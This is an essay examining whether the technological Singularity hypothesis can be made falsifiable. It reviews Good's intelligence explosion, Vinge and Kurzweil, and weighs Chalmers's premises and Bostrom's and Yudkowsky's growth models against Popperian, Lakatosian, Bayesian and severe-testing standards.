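# Can the Technological Singularity Be Stated and Tested as a Scientific Hypothesis?

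## What the Singularity hypothesis is and why its standing is disputed

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point or period at which technological progress speeds itself up so much that it breaks with all earlier human history. Most accounts give the main role to artificial intelligence (AI) and expect machines far more intelligent than people. The Singularity hypothesis is the claim that such a break is coming. Some mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have defended it at length, while critics have dismissed it as speculation or as religion expressed in technical terms. The dispute is partly about evidence, but much of it arises because different writers have used the word "Singularity" for different claims.

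### One word, several claims

The idea predates the computer. According to Eden, Moor and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, the American writer Henry Adams was probably the first to draw history as a curve rising towards a vertical line, in 1909. Adams proposed measuring progress by the coal a society burned, and his formulae put the Singularity at about 2025.

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician, who had died the year before. The obituary recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people know them could not go on. This is Ulam's summary of a talk between friends, and it leaves open which of them chose the word, though later writers often print it as von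 Neumann's own statement. The summary comes straight after a remark by von Neumann that humanity might one day lose interest in science, and it does not mention intelligent machines.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965), is mostly about a theory of the brain, but it is best remembered for one short passage. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought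 it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

Good gives a reason why each machine could design a better one, but he doesn't say how much better it would be or how long the work would take. This matters because, as Walsh (2016) shows in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, if each improvement is half the size of the last, a machine can keep improving itself forever without ever more than doubling its intelligence.

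In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a computer scientist and novelist, adopted Good's mechanism but shifted the emphasis to what people can know. Vinge defined the Singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded". Vinge considered superhuman intelligence its essence and remarked that von Neumann seemed to have had only ordinary progress in mind. Vinge would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Unusually, the essay also describes a world in which the Singularity never comes. In that world, computer hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to improve it further, and people would enjoy a golden age that was also the end of progress.

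The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. He extends long trends in computing and other technologies to about 2045 and expects a "rupture in the fabric of human history" (quoted in Eden and colleagues).

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who favours Good's version, argued in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) that these are different claims. On Kurzweil's view, which Yudkowsky calls accelerating change, technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date future inventions fairly precisely. On Vinge's view, the event horizon, nobody can foresee what a superhuman mind will do without being at least as intelligent, so the future is unpredictable once such minds exist. On Good's view, each gain in intelligence sets off, on average, more than one further gain of similar size, like fissions in a nuclear chain reaction. The three views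 support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, anyone who extends the present trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman machines, predicts what Vinge holds to be unpredictable and assumes that the machines will not change the trend.

The word "singularity" also has a mathematical meaning. The function 1/(1 − t) has a singularity at t = 1 because its value grows without limit as t approaches 1. Some growth models of the Singularity contain such an infinity, but Walsh points out that many proponents argue for nothing so strong. Eden and colleagues think the word comes more from black holes than from mathematics. A black hole has a centre where density becomes infinite, surrounded by a horizon past which an outside observer sees nothing.

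### The attempt to make it a research subject

Amnon Eden, a computer scientist then at the University of Essex, set out to state these claims in a form that researchers could debate. Eden (2016) recalls in *The Singularity Controversy* that by 2009 critics had made many valid points, but it was still unclear what they were attacking. Eden and others organised a track on the Singularity at the European Conference for Computing and Philosophy, in Barcelona in July 2009 and again in Munich in October 2010. The main conclusion was that a proper debate had not yet taken place, so in 2010 they invited experts on both sides to write essays for a book.

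The editors wanted the contributors to turn the Singularity into a "coherent and falsifiable conjecture", one that some possible observation could show to be false. They sent out fifteen questions, including what exactly the hypothesis claims, whether and how anyone can refute or corroborate it, and what is accelerating and by which measure. The volume, *Singularity Hypotheses*, has a 2012 copyright date but reached readers in 2013. The editors asked known critics of each essay for a short rebuttal and printed it directly after the essay, which is the volume's most useful feature. Seventeen of the nineteen essays have at least one rebuttal. Kurzweil and Vinge answer the forecaster Theodore Modis, who argues that the Singularity cannot happen, and the economist Robin Hanson answers two of the essays on machine superintelligence.

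Eden concluded from this work that all careful accounts of a Singularity by the middle of the century share three features: the acceleration of some quantity, a discontinuity that marks a turning point in human history, and superintelligence, meaning minds so far above the human level that IQ tests no longer measure them. The 2012 overview had named only the first two because it treated superintelligence as implied.

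This is a useful way to recognise a Singularity account, but the accounts agree less than they appear to. Eden's examples of acceleration are computations per second per dollar, economic output, the flow of energy through matter and the dates of evolutionary milestones. Any one of these could speed up while the others did not. Eden also suggests that a graph of average IQ might show a radical jump when superintelligence appears. But if IQ tests have lost their meaning by then, it would be hard to tell whether the jump reflected a real change in intelligence or a failure of the tests.

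Eden also found that the word "singularity" covers two different futures, one in which machines become superintelligent and one in which people do, by merging with their technology. Writers on the first tend to fear it and writers on the second tend to look forward to it, and Eden blames much of the confusion in the press on mixing up the two. Vinge had allowed for both and thought amplifying human intelligence was probably the easier way. The difference also matters for testing, since a brain implant that improved memory would be evidence for the second future but hardly any for Good's intelligence explosion.

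Eden also distinguishes scientific hypotheses from film plots, complaining that critics often attack the robot uprising of *Terminator*, which most serious authors reject. Those authors worry instead about indifferent machines that would harm people much as road builders destroy an anthill. The complaint is fair, because refuting the *Terminator* scenario does not refute theirs. However, the distinction does little to show which claims are scientific, because a claim about indifferent machines is no easier to check than a claim about hostile ones.

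### Acceleration without a unique break

One contributor, the astrophysicist Chaisson (2012), did use a measurable quantity, energy rate density, in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*. This is the energy that passes through a system each second per unit of its mass. It is about 0.0002 watts per kilogram for the Sun, 2 for a human body, 15 for a human brain and 2,700 for a Boeing 747. Chaisson plots such figures against the date each kind of system first appeared, over nearly 14 billion years, and finds that the curve climbs ever more steeply.

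Eden calls this a powerful counterargument to the Singularity because it accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity. Chaisson, however, uses "singularity" for any great evolutionary milestone, including the origin of life and the birth of language. He agrees that a technological one is near but denies that it will be more important than the earlier ones. He also writes that his data are not accurate enough to test the fear that runaway machines will supplant people.

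In the printed reply, Modis calls energy rate density the best attempt to quantify complexity that he has seen, but objects that nobody will believe a jet engine is a thousand times more complex than a mammal. The measure also falls slightly over some thirty years of progress in computing. Chaisson calculates 32 watts per kilogram for a Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s and 28 for a recent laptop. Energy rate density does not track the intelligence that Good expected to explode.

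### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Chaisson describes his main curve as exponential, and Vinge wrote of an "exponential runaway". The word "exponential" has an exact meaning, and much of the later argument depends on it.

A growth rate is usually the percentage by which a quantity rises in a given time. Under exponential growth, that percentage stays the same, and so does the doubling time, as with money at fixed compound interest. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the simplest case, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into a finite time and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. The table compares two quantities that both start at 1 and reach 2 after ten years.

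| Year | Exponential: value | Exponential: growth rate per year | Hyperbolic: value | Hyperbolic: growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.9% | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 2 | 6.9% | 2 | 10% |
| 15 | 2.8 | 6.9% | 4 | 20% |
| 17.5 | 3.4 | 6.9% | 8 | 40% |
| 18.75 | 3.7 | 6.9% | 16 | 80% |
| 20 | 4 | 6.9% | infinite | infinite |

(The rates are those at the given moment. The hyperbolic value is 20/(20 − t), where t is the year.)

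The two columns of values are hard to tell apart for the first ten years, but by year 20 one quantity has quadrupled while the hyperbolic one has become infinite. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic model must fail before its final date, and its claim is about the years leading up to that date. Other curves lie between the two, with a percentage growth rate that rises without limit but values that stay finite at every date.

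Exponential growth can be quite slow. Thorstad (2024), a philosopher and critic of the hypothesis, calculates in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would need almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. He adds that "accelerating" is ambiguous, because a quantity that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 gains more units at each step but grows at a constant percentage rate. Walsh raises a related worry that exponential growth would become a straight line if researchers measured intelligence on a logarithmic scale, where each step stands for a multiplication. Anyone who calls growth in intelligence explosive therefore first has to say what the units are.

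Chaisson's figures for human society rise from 3 watts per kilogram for hunter-gatherers 300,000 years ago to 10 for farmers 10,000 years ago, 50 for the industrial societies that began nearly two centuries ago, and 200 for today's most developed countries. The doubling time falls from roughly 170,000 years to about 4,000 and then to about a century, so the growth is much faster than exponential. But his average for all of humanity today is only 50, the same as for the early industrial societies, so the last and steepest rise appears only if one follows the most developed countries alone.

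Some versions of the hypothesis predicted dates that have already passed. Adams's was 2025 and Good's was within the twentieth century, while Vinge's window stays open until 2030. A missed date shows that a forecast was wrong, but Good's mechanism could still be sound and merely late. The event horizon version is harder to test, since in its strong form it rules out any prediction about what comes after the horizon. A hyperbolic curve is easier to test, because data can depart from it long before the final year. Which of these versions, if any, could evidence show to be false?

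## The standards a scientific hypothesis has to meet

Philosophers and statisticians have proposed several standards for scientific claims, and these standards don't always give the same result. The easiest way to compare them is to apply each one to the simplest version of the Singularity hypothesis, "a Singularity will occur".

### Refutation, dates and thresholds

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* traces this view to a contrast he noticed as a young man between Einstein and Freud. Einstein's theory implied that light bends towards massive bodies, which was very unlikely according to the physics of the day, and Arthur Eddington's measurements in 1919 could have refuted the theory. Popper could think of no human behaviour that would contradict psychoanalysis.

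Popper's standard relies on an asymmetry. No number of black ravens proves that all ravens are black, but one white raven refutes it (an example from Buchholz and Raidl's *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, 2022). Claims that something exists have the opposite asymmetry. One unicorn would prove that unicorns exist, but no search could prove that they don't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives this as one of his reasons for rejecting verifiability, an older criterion that counts "unicorns exist" as scientific.

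Like the claim that unicorns exist, "A Singularity will occur" can be proved true but not false. A Singularity tomorrow would prove it true, but if none had happened by the year 3000, one could still happen later. The opposite claim, "No Singularity will ever occur", which is roughly Modis's position, passes Popper's test because a single Singularity would prove it false. That doesn't make it any more likely to be true, since falsifiability is only about whether an observation could prove a claim false.

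Adding a date and a threshold makes the claim testable, as the table shows. World economic output is only an example of something to measure.

| Version of the claim | What would refute it | Earliest refutation |
|---|---|---|
| A Singularity will occur. | Nothing | Never |
| A Singularity will occur by the end of 2045. | General agreement that none has occurred | 2046 |
| World economic output will double within a single year by the end of 2045. | Statistics with no such doubling | 2046 |
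| World economic output will grow faster in 2027–2036 than in 2017–2026, and faster again in 2037–2046. | Statistics with no such rise | 2037 |

A predicted date does little to make the Singularity testable without a threshold for deciding whether it has occurred. Popper thought that testing always ends with scientists deciding to accept a particular report of the form "there is an X at this place and time", and he compared this decision to a jury's verdict. Scientists deciding in 2046 whether a Singularity had occurred would first have to agree on what the word meant, and by then both sides would know which meaning suited them. Popper therefore insisted that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". The physicist Heinz von Foerster risked refutation in this way in 1960 with a dated forecast about human population.

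Precision makes a claim less likely to be true. "A Singularity will occur by 2045" cannot be more probable than "a Singularity will occur", because the first implies the second. Popper welcomed this because he thought the most informative theories were the improbable ones that survived testing. But it gives forecasters who mainly want to avoid being wrong a reason to stay vague.

The essayist Freddie deBoer argues in *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event* that nobody has set clear criteria for runaway AI or a test for whether it is under way, so nobody can ever declare a prediction about it wrong. He adds that this vagueness is useful to journalists who want readers, researchers who want grants and companies that want a higher share price. He is right about the undated sentence, but his conclusion that the singularity is not a scientific concept at all would follow only if nobody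 could supply the criteria. The last two rows of the table supply some. These criteria may not capture the original idea, however, because a year in which output doubled would not necessarily be a break in human history. If the precise claim failed, a believer could answer that it had never been the real hypothesis.

### Whether anyone can predict the growth of knowledge

Popper also objected to any forecasting of history. He used the term historicism for the belief that history follows its own laws towards a fixed end, and Marxism was his main example. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that nobody can predict future knowledge by scientific methods, because anyone who could state a future discovery now would already have made it. It follows that nobody can predict the course of history. Extending a trend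 doesn't avoid the problem, because a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that keep it going.

A Singularity would depend on discoveries nobody has made yet, so the argument seems to apply directly. In *The same old historicism, now on AI*, Perone accuses futurists of treating exponential curves as laws of history in the way Popper attacked. Perone does not object to such predictions, only to presenting them as science.

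The usual reply is that a model can predict the rate of discovery without predicting what will be discovered. A physicist can say how many atoms in a lump of radium will decay over the next century without knowing which ones. In 1965 Gordon Moore, an engineer who later co-founded Intel, projected how many components would fit on a chip without knowing how later engineers would make them fit. Popper himself said that his argument did not rule out testing economic theories by predicting what would happen under stated conditions. By that standard, "a Singularity will occur" is a prophecy, while "if machines take over AI research, and the returns to that research stay high enough, progress will speed up" is a conditional prediction of a kind he accepted.

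The reply is valid but limited, because the rate of discovery is harder to predict than the decay of radium. Physicists have good reason to expect radium's decay rate to stay the same, but the rate of discovery depends partly on how hard the remaining discoveries are, which nobody can know in advance. Forecasts of that rate therefore become less reliable the further they extend beyond the data. A comment under Perone's post by a former analyst at the research firm Gartner gives some idea of how reliable forecasts can be. Audits found that the analyst's team, which covered information security, was right about 82 percent of the time. Yet the analyst also writes that making five-year predictions for more than five years leads to "humility (or denial)", because forecasters then see how their predictions turn out.

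### New facts or new dates

In practice, one failed prediction rarely ends a theory, because the prediction also depends on instruments and auxiliary assumptions, any of which may be at fault. The philosopher Imre Lakatos built his account of science around this problem. As Buchholz and Raidl explain it, scientists work within research programmes, each with a hard core that they don't expose to refutation and a surrounding belt of hypotheses that they are willing to change. They can save almost any theory by altering the belt, so Lakatos judged each alteration by what it adds. A change is acceptable if the new version explains more than the old one and agrees with the evidence, but not if it only explains the failure away. Popper had already criticised Marxists for this. In his view, they began with real predictions and, when these failed, added assumptions to protect the theory.

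For the Singularity, the hard core is Good's feedback loop. The protective belt contains the dates, the choice of technology and auxiliary assumptions. In a reply printed in the volume edited by Eden and colleagues, Vinge expects automation to take over more and more human abilities "in the absence of technological surprises and classical disasters", such as nuclear war. The exception for war is fair, because everyone would know whether a nuclear war had happened. The exception for technological surprises is much looser, because a stall in AI progress would itself be one.

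The predicted dates have changed. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. In 1996 Yudkowsky gave 2021 for the Singularity, and in 2007 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that a coordinated effort could bring it about by roughly 2016. Lakatos would have called a programme degenerating if its whole record were postponed dates, because a later date on its own adds no content. But these predictions come from different people with different theories, so they don't show one theory repeatedly postponing its date. Kurzweil has been more consistent than his critics sometimes imply, and in a 2009 interview he repeated his book's date of 2045.

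Lakatos judged a research programme by whether it predicted anything new. Astronomers, for example, used Newton's theory to predict the return of Halley's comet. For the Singularity hypothesis, one candidate is the prediction that AI progress will speed up as AI systems take over the research, even if the amount of hardware and the number of human researchers stay fixed. Someone who expects each advance to be harder than the last would predict a slowdown under the same conditions, so measuring the rate of progress could favour one side. Predicting only that AI will keep improving would not help the hypothesis, since most of its opponents expect that too.

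On Lakatos's account, scientists give up a hypothesis only when a better one replaces it, so critics of the singularity hypothesis need to do more than point to missed dates. They should propose a rival, such as steady exponential growth, and show that it accounts for the evidence better.

### The record of AI predictions

Missed dates have led some critics to doubt the forecasters rather than the theory. The Scientific American column *In the Year 9595* expresses suspicion of any prophet who expects the biggest event in history to happen within their own lifetime, and calls for a forecast with a more distant date, such as 2525 or 7510.

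In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested, among other things, the suspicion that forecasters tend to predict human-level AI just within their own lifetimes. Among 257 published predictions about AI, going back to 1950, they found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Most of the dates were still in the future, so instead of counting successes they looked for patterns that would suggest the forecasters knew something. More than a third of the predictions placed human-level AI between 15 and 25 years after the time of writing, whenever that was. Experts disagreed widely with one another, and their predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala also compared the predicted dates with the forecasters' life expectancies, and found no tendency for the dates to fall just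 before the end of the forecasters' expected lifetimes.

One of these findings, the apparent match between experts and non-experts, came from a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, found the error when she reanalysed the data, and Sotala acknowledged it publicly. In the corrected data the groups differ, and researchers who worked specifically on human-level AI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers did. This may be because they know more, or because optimists choose the field. In a 2016 review for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making foundation, Luke Muehlhauser found that the early optimism was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers have often exaggerated it.

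The clustering at 15 to 25 years is still a reason to doubt the forecasts, because a method that gives much the same number of years in 1970 and in 2010 probably doesn't depend on the evidence. Like a missed date, this counts against the forecasts rather than against Good's mechanism. The predictions also concern human-level AI, which is only a first step towards a Singularity.

### How much the evidence supports the claim

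Popper's standard gives a yes-or-no answer, and Buchholz and Raidl note that it does not extend directly to claims about probability. If a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of a Singularity by 2045 and none occurs by then, the forecast may still have been sound, because it allowed a 30 percent chance of that outcome. Bayesian reasoning deals with degrees of belief instead. It starts with a prior, the probability of a hypothesis before new evidence arrives, and adjusts it according to how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

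Suppose that someone gives the Singularity a prior of 10 percent. A new finding then appears that had a probability of 0.6 if the hypothesis is true and 0.3 if it is false. The new probability is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.06 / 0.33 ≈ 18%.

Suppose the hypothesis is true in 100 of 1,000 possible worlds, and the finding turns up in 60 of those and in 270 of the other 900. Of the 330 worlds with the finding, 60 are heading for a Singularity, or about 18 percent. The hypothesis is still improbable, even though the finding is twice as likely if it is true. Three independent findings of the same strength would raise the figure to about 47 percent. Three reports of the same trend would not, because they are not independent.

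On this approach, even the undated sentence can lose support as years pass without a Singularity, though no single year refutes it. A person might give a 25 percent chance to a Singularity by 2045, 25 percent to a later one and 50 percent to none at all. If 2045 passes without one, the first possibility drops out and the chance of a Singularity ever occurring falls from 50 to 33 percent.

The weak point is how the probabilities are chosen. To say that a finding has a probability of 0.6 if "a Singularity will occur" is true, we have to know what the hypothesis predicts, and that sentence alone doesn't specify it. A believer can therefore assign a high probability to any good news about AI. The prior probability of the hypothesis is also disputed, and Thorstad argues that such an ambitious claim starts with a heavy burden of proof.

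"There is not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity," the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2008, in an often quoted passage that Perone reprints. His dismissal is best read as a claim about priors and evidence. Pinker argued that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely or even possible, and he listed the domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars of his childhood that never arrived. This is a fair argument for a low prior, but Pinker listed only failures. He could also have listed things that people imagined long before they existed, such as moon landings and video calls. The better reply is that Good proposed a mechanism that can be checked against evidence, rather than arguing from what he could imagine. In Bayesian terms, "not the slightest reason" means that no finding so far is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it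 is false, which is a very strong claim. Pinker's other point, that "sheer processing power" does not solve every problem, is stronger. It counts against forecasts that rest on faster chips alone, and Chalmers, a leading defender of the hypothesis, agrees that speed is not enough.

### Tests that a false claim would fail

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) that evidence supports a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that it would very probably have failed if it were false. Agreement between the evidence and the claim is not enough. For example, if a teacher gives every student full marks, the marks are not evidence that any particular student knows the material, even if that student does.

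The finding in the Bayesian example does badly by this standard. It had a probability of 0.3 even if no Singularity was coming, so a false claim would have passed the test three times in ten. Much of the usual evidence is worse, because computers would probably have become cheaper for decades and AI systems would probably have kept improving on benchmarks under ordinary exponential progress too. The bare sentence "a Singularity will occur" cannot pass a severe test because it could not fail any test.

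Curves fitted to the past raise a similar problem. Popper thought simple hypotheses were easier to refute than complex ones, and Buchholz and Raidl give his example of a straight line and a parabola. The parabola can fit any data that the line can, and much other data, so a good fit is less impressive. A good fit is also less impressive for growth curves with several adjustable constants. If an author also chooses which historical events to plot after seeing the curve, a close fit is nearly guaranteed. A prediction about future data is a harder test, provided ordinary growth would probably not produce the same result.

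Mayo and the Bayesians disagree about whether hypotheses should have prior probabilities, but their advice on the Singularity is much the same, which is to look for observations that would be surprising unless the feedback loop were real.

### The comparison with religion

Some critics say the hypothesis is a matter of faith. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in the volume edited by Eden and colleagues, describes the outlook of Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler as "techno-supernaturalism". These writers promise minds that live on as software, simulations of the dead run by future machines, and bliss, much as religions promise an immortal soul, resurrection and bliss. The language is similar too. The medieval rabbi Maimonides taught that nobody on earth can comprehend the bliss of the world to come, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that the happiness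 of posthumans lies far beyond human feelings. Geraci, in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, traces such beliefs to Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world and notes that other approaches are common in Japan.

Proudfoot herself gives the best reply in a footnote, saying that the comfort people draw from the Singularity does not falsify it. The source of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true. Most of her examples also concern immortality and copying minds into computers, and Good's intelligence explosion requires neither. But one of her points does affect testing. If only posthumans can understand posthuman life, people cannot check a description of it.

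According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper allowed that unscientific ideas could still be enlightening, and his criterion makes psychoanalysis a pre-science but astrology a pseudoscience. The Singularity hypothesis, when stated without a date, seems closer to a pre-science. It becomes pseudoscience when someone presents it as an established result or keeps explaining away its failures.

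In the volume edited by Eden and colleagues, the computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord, with Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, argues that belief in the Singularity is fideism, meaning belief with little or no evidence. A believer can escape the charge by perceiving the event directly or by giving a valid argument from premises that are at least probable. They allow the Singularity a century to arrive, and they accept that the main argument for it, Chalmers's version of Good's, is valid. But they think its first premise, that there will be human-level AI, is improbable. They wrote that in 2012 a sharp toddler was far better at conversation than any machine, and no machine could turn the mathematical description of a simple function into a working program, as beginning students do. They also suggest that human minds may process information in ways that no ordinary computer can, and complain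 that no advocate has explained how superhuman intelligence would differ from human intelligence. They conclude that believers in the Singularity lack good grounds, but not that it won't happen.

Vinge replied in print that pure deduction is of little use outside mathematics, and that people planning for the future have to consider several scenarios and watch for symptoms and benchmarks. He welcomed the programming task as a milestone and thought it might already be achievable. He answered the complaint about superhuman intelligence with the example of a machine that can pass for a human in conversation and is then run at a much higher speed. Michael Anissimov, who also replied, saw no evidence that brains do anything an ordinary computer could not do.

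The demand for direct perception is too strict for any forecast, since nobody can perceive a future event. The charge of fideism therefore depends on whether the premises are probable. The evidence once counted against the first premise but now favors it, because AI systems converse fluently and write programs far harder than those in an introductory class. The paper's complaint about superhuman intelligence is harder to answer, because Vinge's example describes a faster mind and the paper had already argued that speed alone is not what matters. The paper also gives little attention to the later premises, which lead from human-level AI to machines far beyond it. A machine that can write a student's program is only indirect evidence for those later premises.

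## Breaking the claim into premises that can each be wrong

A prediction of a Singularity may not be testable as a whole for decades, but the argument for it can be broken into separate premises, some of which may be testable much sooner. The argument fails if any one of these premises is false.

### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's argument in this form so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" is more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" outstrips the cleverest person by as wide a margin as that person outstrips a mouse. The argument then runs as follows:

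1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. So AI++ will exist within centuries, give or take one.

Every line of the argument assumes that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build other intelligent systems. Chalmers calls such obstacles defeaters, and his examples include nuclear war, a ban and lack of interest. He limits the term to events that keep designers from using an ability they have, because the conclusion would be almost empty if anything that prevented a Singularity counted as a defeater. He counts a shortage of resources as a defeater, though he allows in a footnote that some shortages might instead mean that the designers never had the ability. This affects how the argument can be tested, because a slowdown caused by scarce chips or electricity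 would count against it only if the shortage were treated as a lack of ability rather than as a defeater.

Chalmers has two reasons for expecting human-level AI. The brain appears to be a physical machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should manage it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected to the evolutionary argument that even if intelligence evolves on very few planets, anyone considering the question must live on one of them, so our existence is little evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. Chalmers (2012), in a reply also called *The Singularity*, accepted this objection and gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. In 2010 he had put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half.

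The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to create greater intelligence. Making a brain simulation more accurate only makes it a closer copy of the brain. With machine learning, however, engineers can usually improve the learning algorithm or train it for longer. Today's AI systems come from machine learning, which is one of the methods Chalmers considered favourable to this step.

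### The proportionality thesis

The step from AI+ to AI++ is the hardest to defend, and it rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: if one system is more intelligent than another by some factor, the best system it can design is better by at least that factor. Write G(x) for the intelligence of x and G′(x) for the intelligence of the best system that x can design. For any two systems a and b in the line of succession, with a the more intelligent, the thesis is that

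G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

Suppose people score 100 on some scale and can build a machine that scores 110. The machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its makers, so by the thesis it can build something at least 10 percent better than they could, with a score of at least 121. If the machine's best design scores only 115.5, the thesis is false, because a 10 percent increase in intelligence improved the best available design by only 5 percent, from 110 to 115.5. Chalmers gives gains that halve at each step as an example of how the thesis might fail.

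| Round | Gains of 10% every time | Gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 |

If the gains stay constant, the score passes a hundred times the human level in the 49th round. If the gains halve each round, as in Walsh's example, the score levels off, here at about 21 percent above the human level.

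The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised this objection, and Chalmers answered that his argument stipulates steps of at least a fixed size, which rules out a series of shrinking steps. That is correct, but it leaves open why steps that large should keep coming. Chalmers agrees that this is the key issue, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper concentrated on it.

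The thesis is also stronger than the conclusion requires. Chalmers notes that it need only hold for one kind of system and for enough rounds to reach superintelligence. The score can also grow without limit even if the gains shrink. If the gain in round n is 10/n percent (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), the score eventually passes any level, but it takes about 620 rounds to double, which is too slow to count as an explosion. A tester therefore has to measure how quickly the gains shrink, not just whether they do.

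The date of a singularity also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. A theorem in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that a process of repeated improvements reaches infinity at a finite date only if the gains add up without limit and the durations of the rounds add up to a finite total. Gains of 10 percent a round, at one round a year, give ordinary exponential growth. Chalmers gets a true singularity by assuming that each machine also runs twice as fast as the one before. If the first round takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so infinitely many rounds fit into four years. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics would stop this well short of infinity.

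Someone in an audience at Berkeley offered Chalmers a parody of the argument. In the parody, a superteacher is a teacher better than any existing one. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers thinks proportionality probably fails here, because a teacher who is 10 percent better need not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and because the human brain limits how good a teacher can get. AI design may well be different, but showing this takes evidence about AI design, because the form of the argument alone doesn't establish it.

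For readers who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing, Chalmers restates the argument with two narrower abilities. Improving the first, such as programming, has to make a machine better at building better programmers. The second, such as scientific reasoning, has to improve along with the first. This version is easier to test, but the link between the two abilities is an extra premise that could be false, since machines could become superb programmers without becoming much better at anything else.

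### Bostrom and Yudkowsky on the return to effort

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) puts the same issue into an equation, which *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group, sets out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. The equation in effect defines recalcitrance as effort divided by results, so it cannot be wrong, but a claim about how optimisation power and recalcitrance change as intelligence rises could be.

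Suppose that the system does all the work of improving itself, so that effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, then dI/dt = cI, where c is a constant, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the two cancel out and growth is linear. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, then dI/dt = cI², and intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date. In Bostrom's example, recalcitrance falls, and intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is up a thousandfold just before month 18 and becomes infinite at month 18. These figures fit a model in which the system and its human developers contribute equally at the start and the human effort then stays constant. Bostrom thinks the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence will very likely take between minutes and years, rather than decades.

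Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks what return a system gets from reinvesting its cognitive ability in improving that ability. He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, where k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to, was 1.0006. The reaction doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came from slow secondary decays. If the fast neutrons alone had given the same k, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Two processes with the same return can therefore grow at very different speeds if their generation times differ.

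Yudkowsky sorts opinions about AI by their implied k. A k below 1 implies a "fizzle". For example, if returns grow only with the logarithm of the work put in, an AI that invests 100 units of work gets back 4.61. If it reinvests those as well, it gets 4.65, and further reinvestment barely changes that. A k slightly above 1 implies a "combustion", in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. A k far above 1, with quick reinvestment, implies an explosion. Yudkowsky defends this last view partly by citing the fossil record. Getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so each gain in intelligence was apparently not much harder than the one before. He admits that this is a great simplification. The evidence also comes from natural selection, and the problem may be harder or easier for AI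 researchers.

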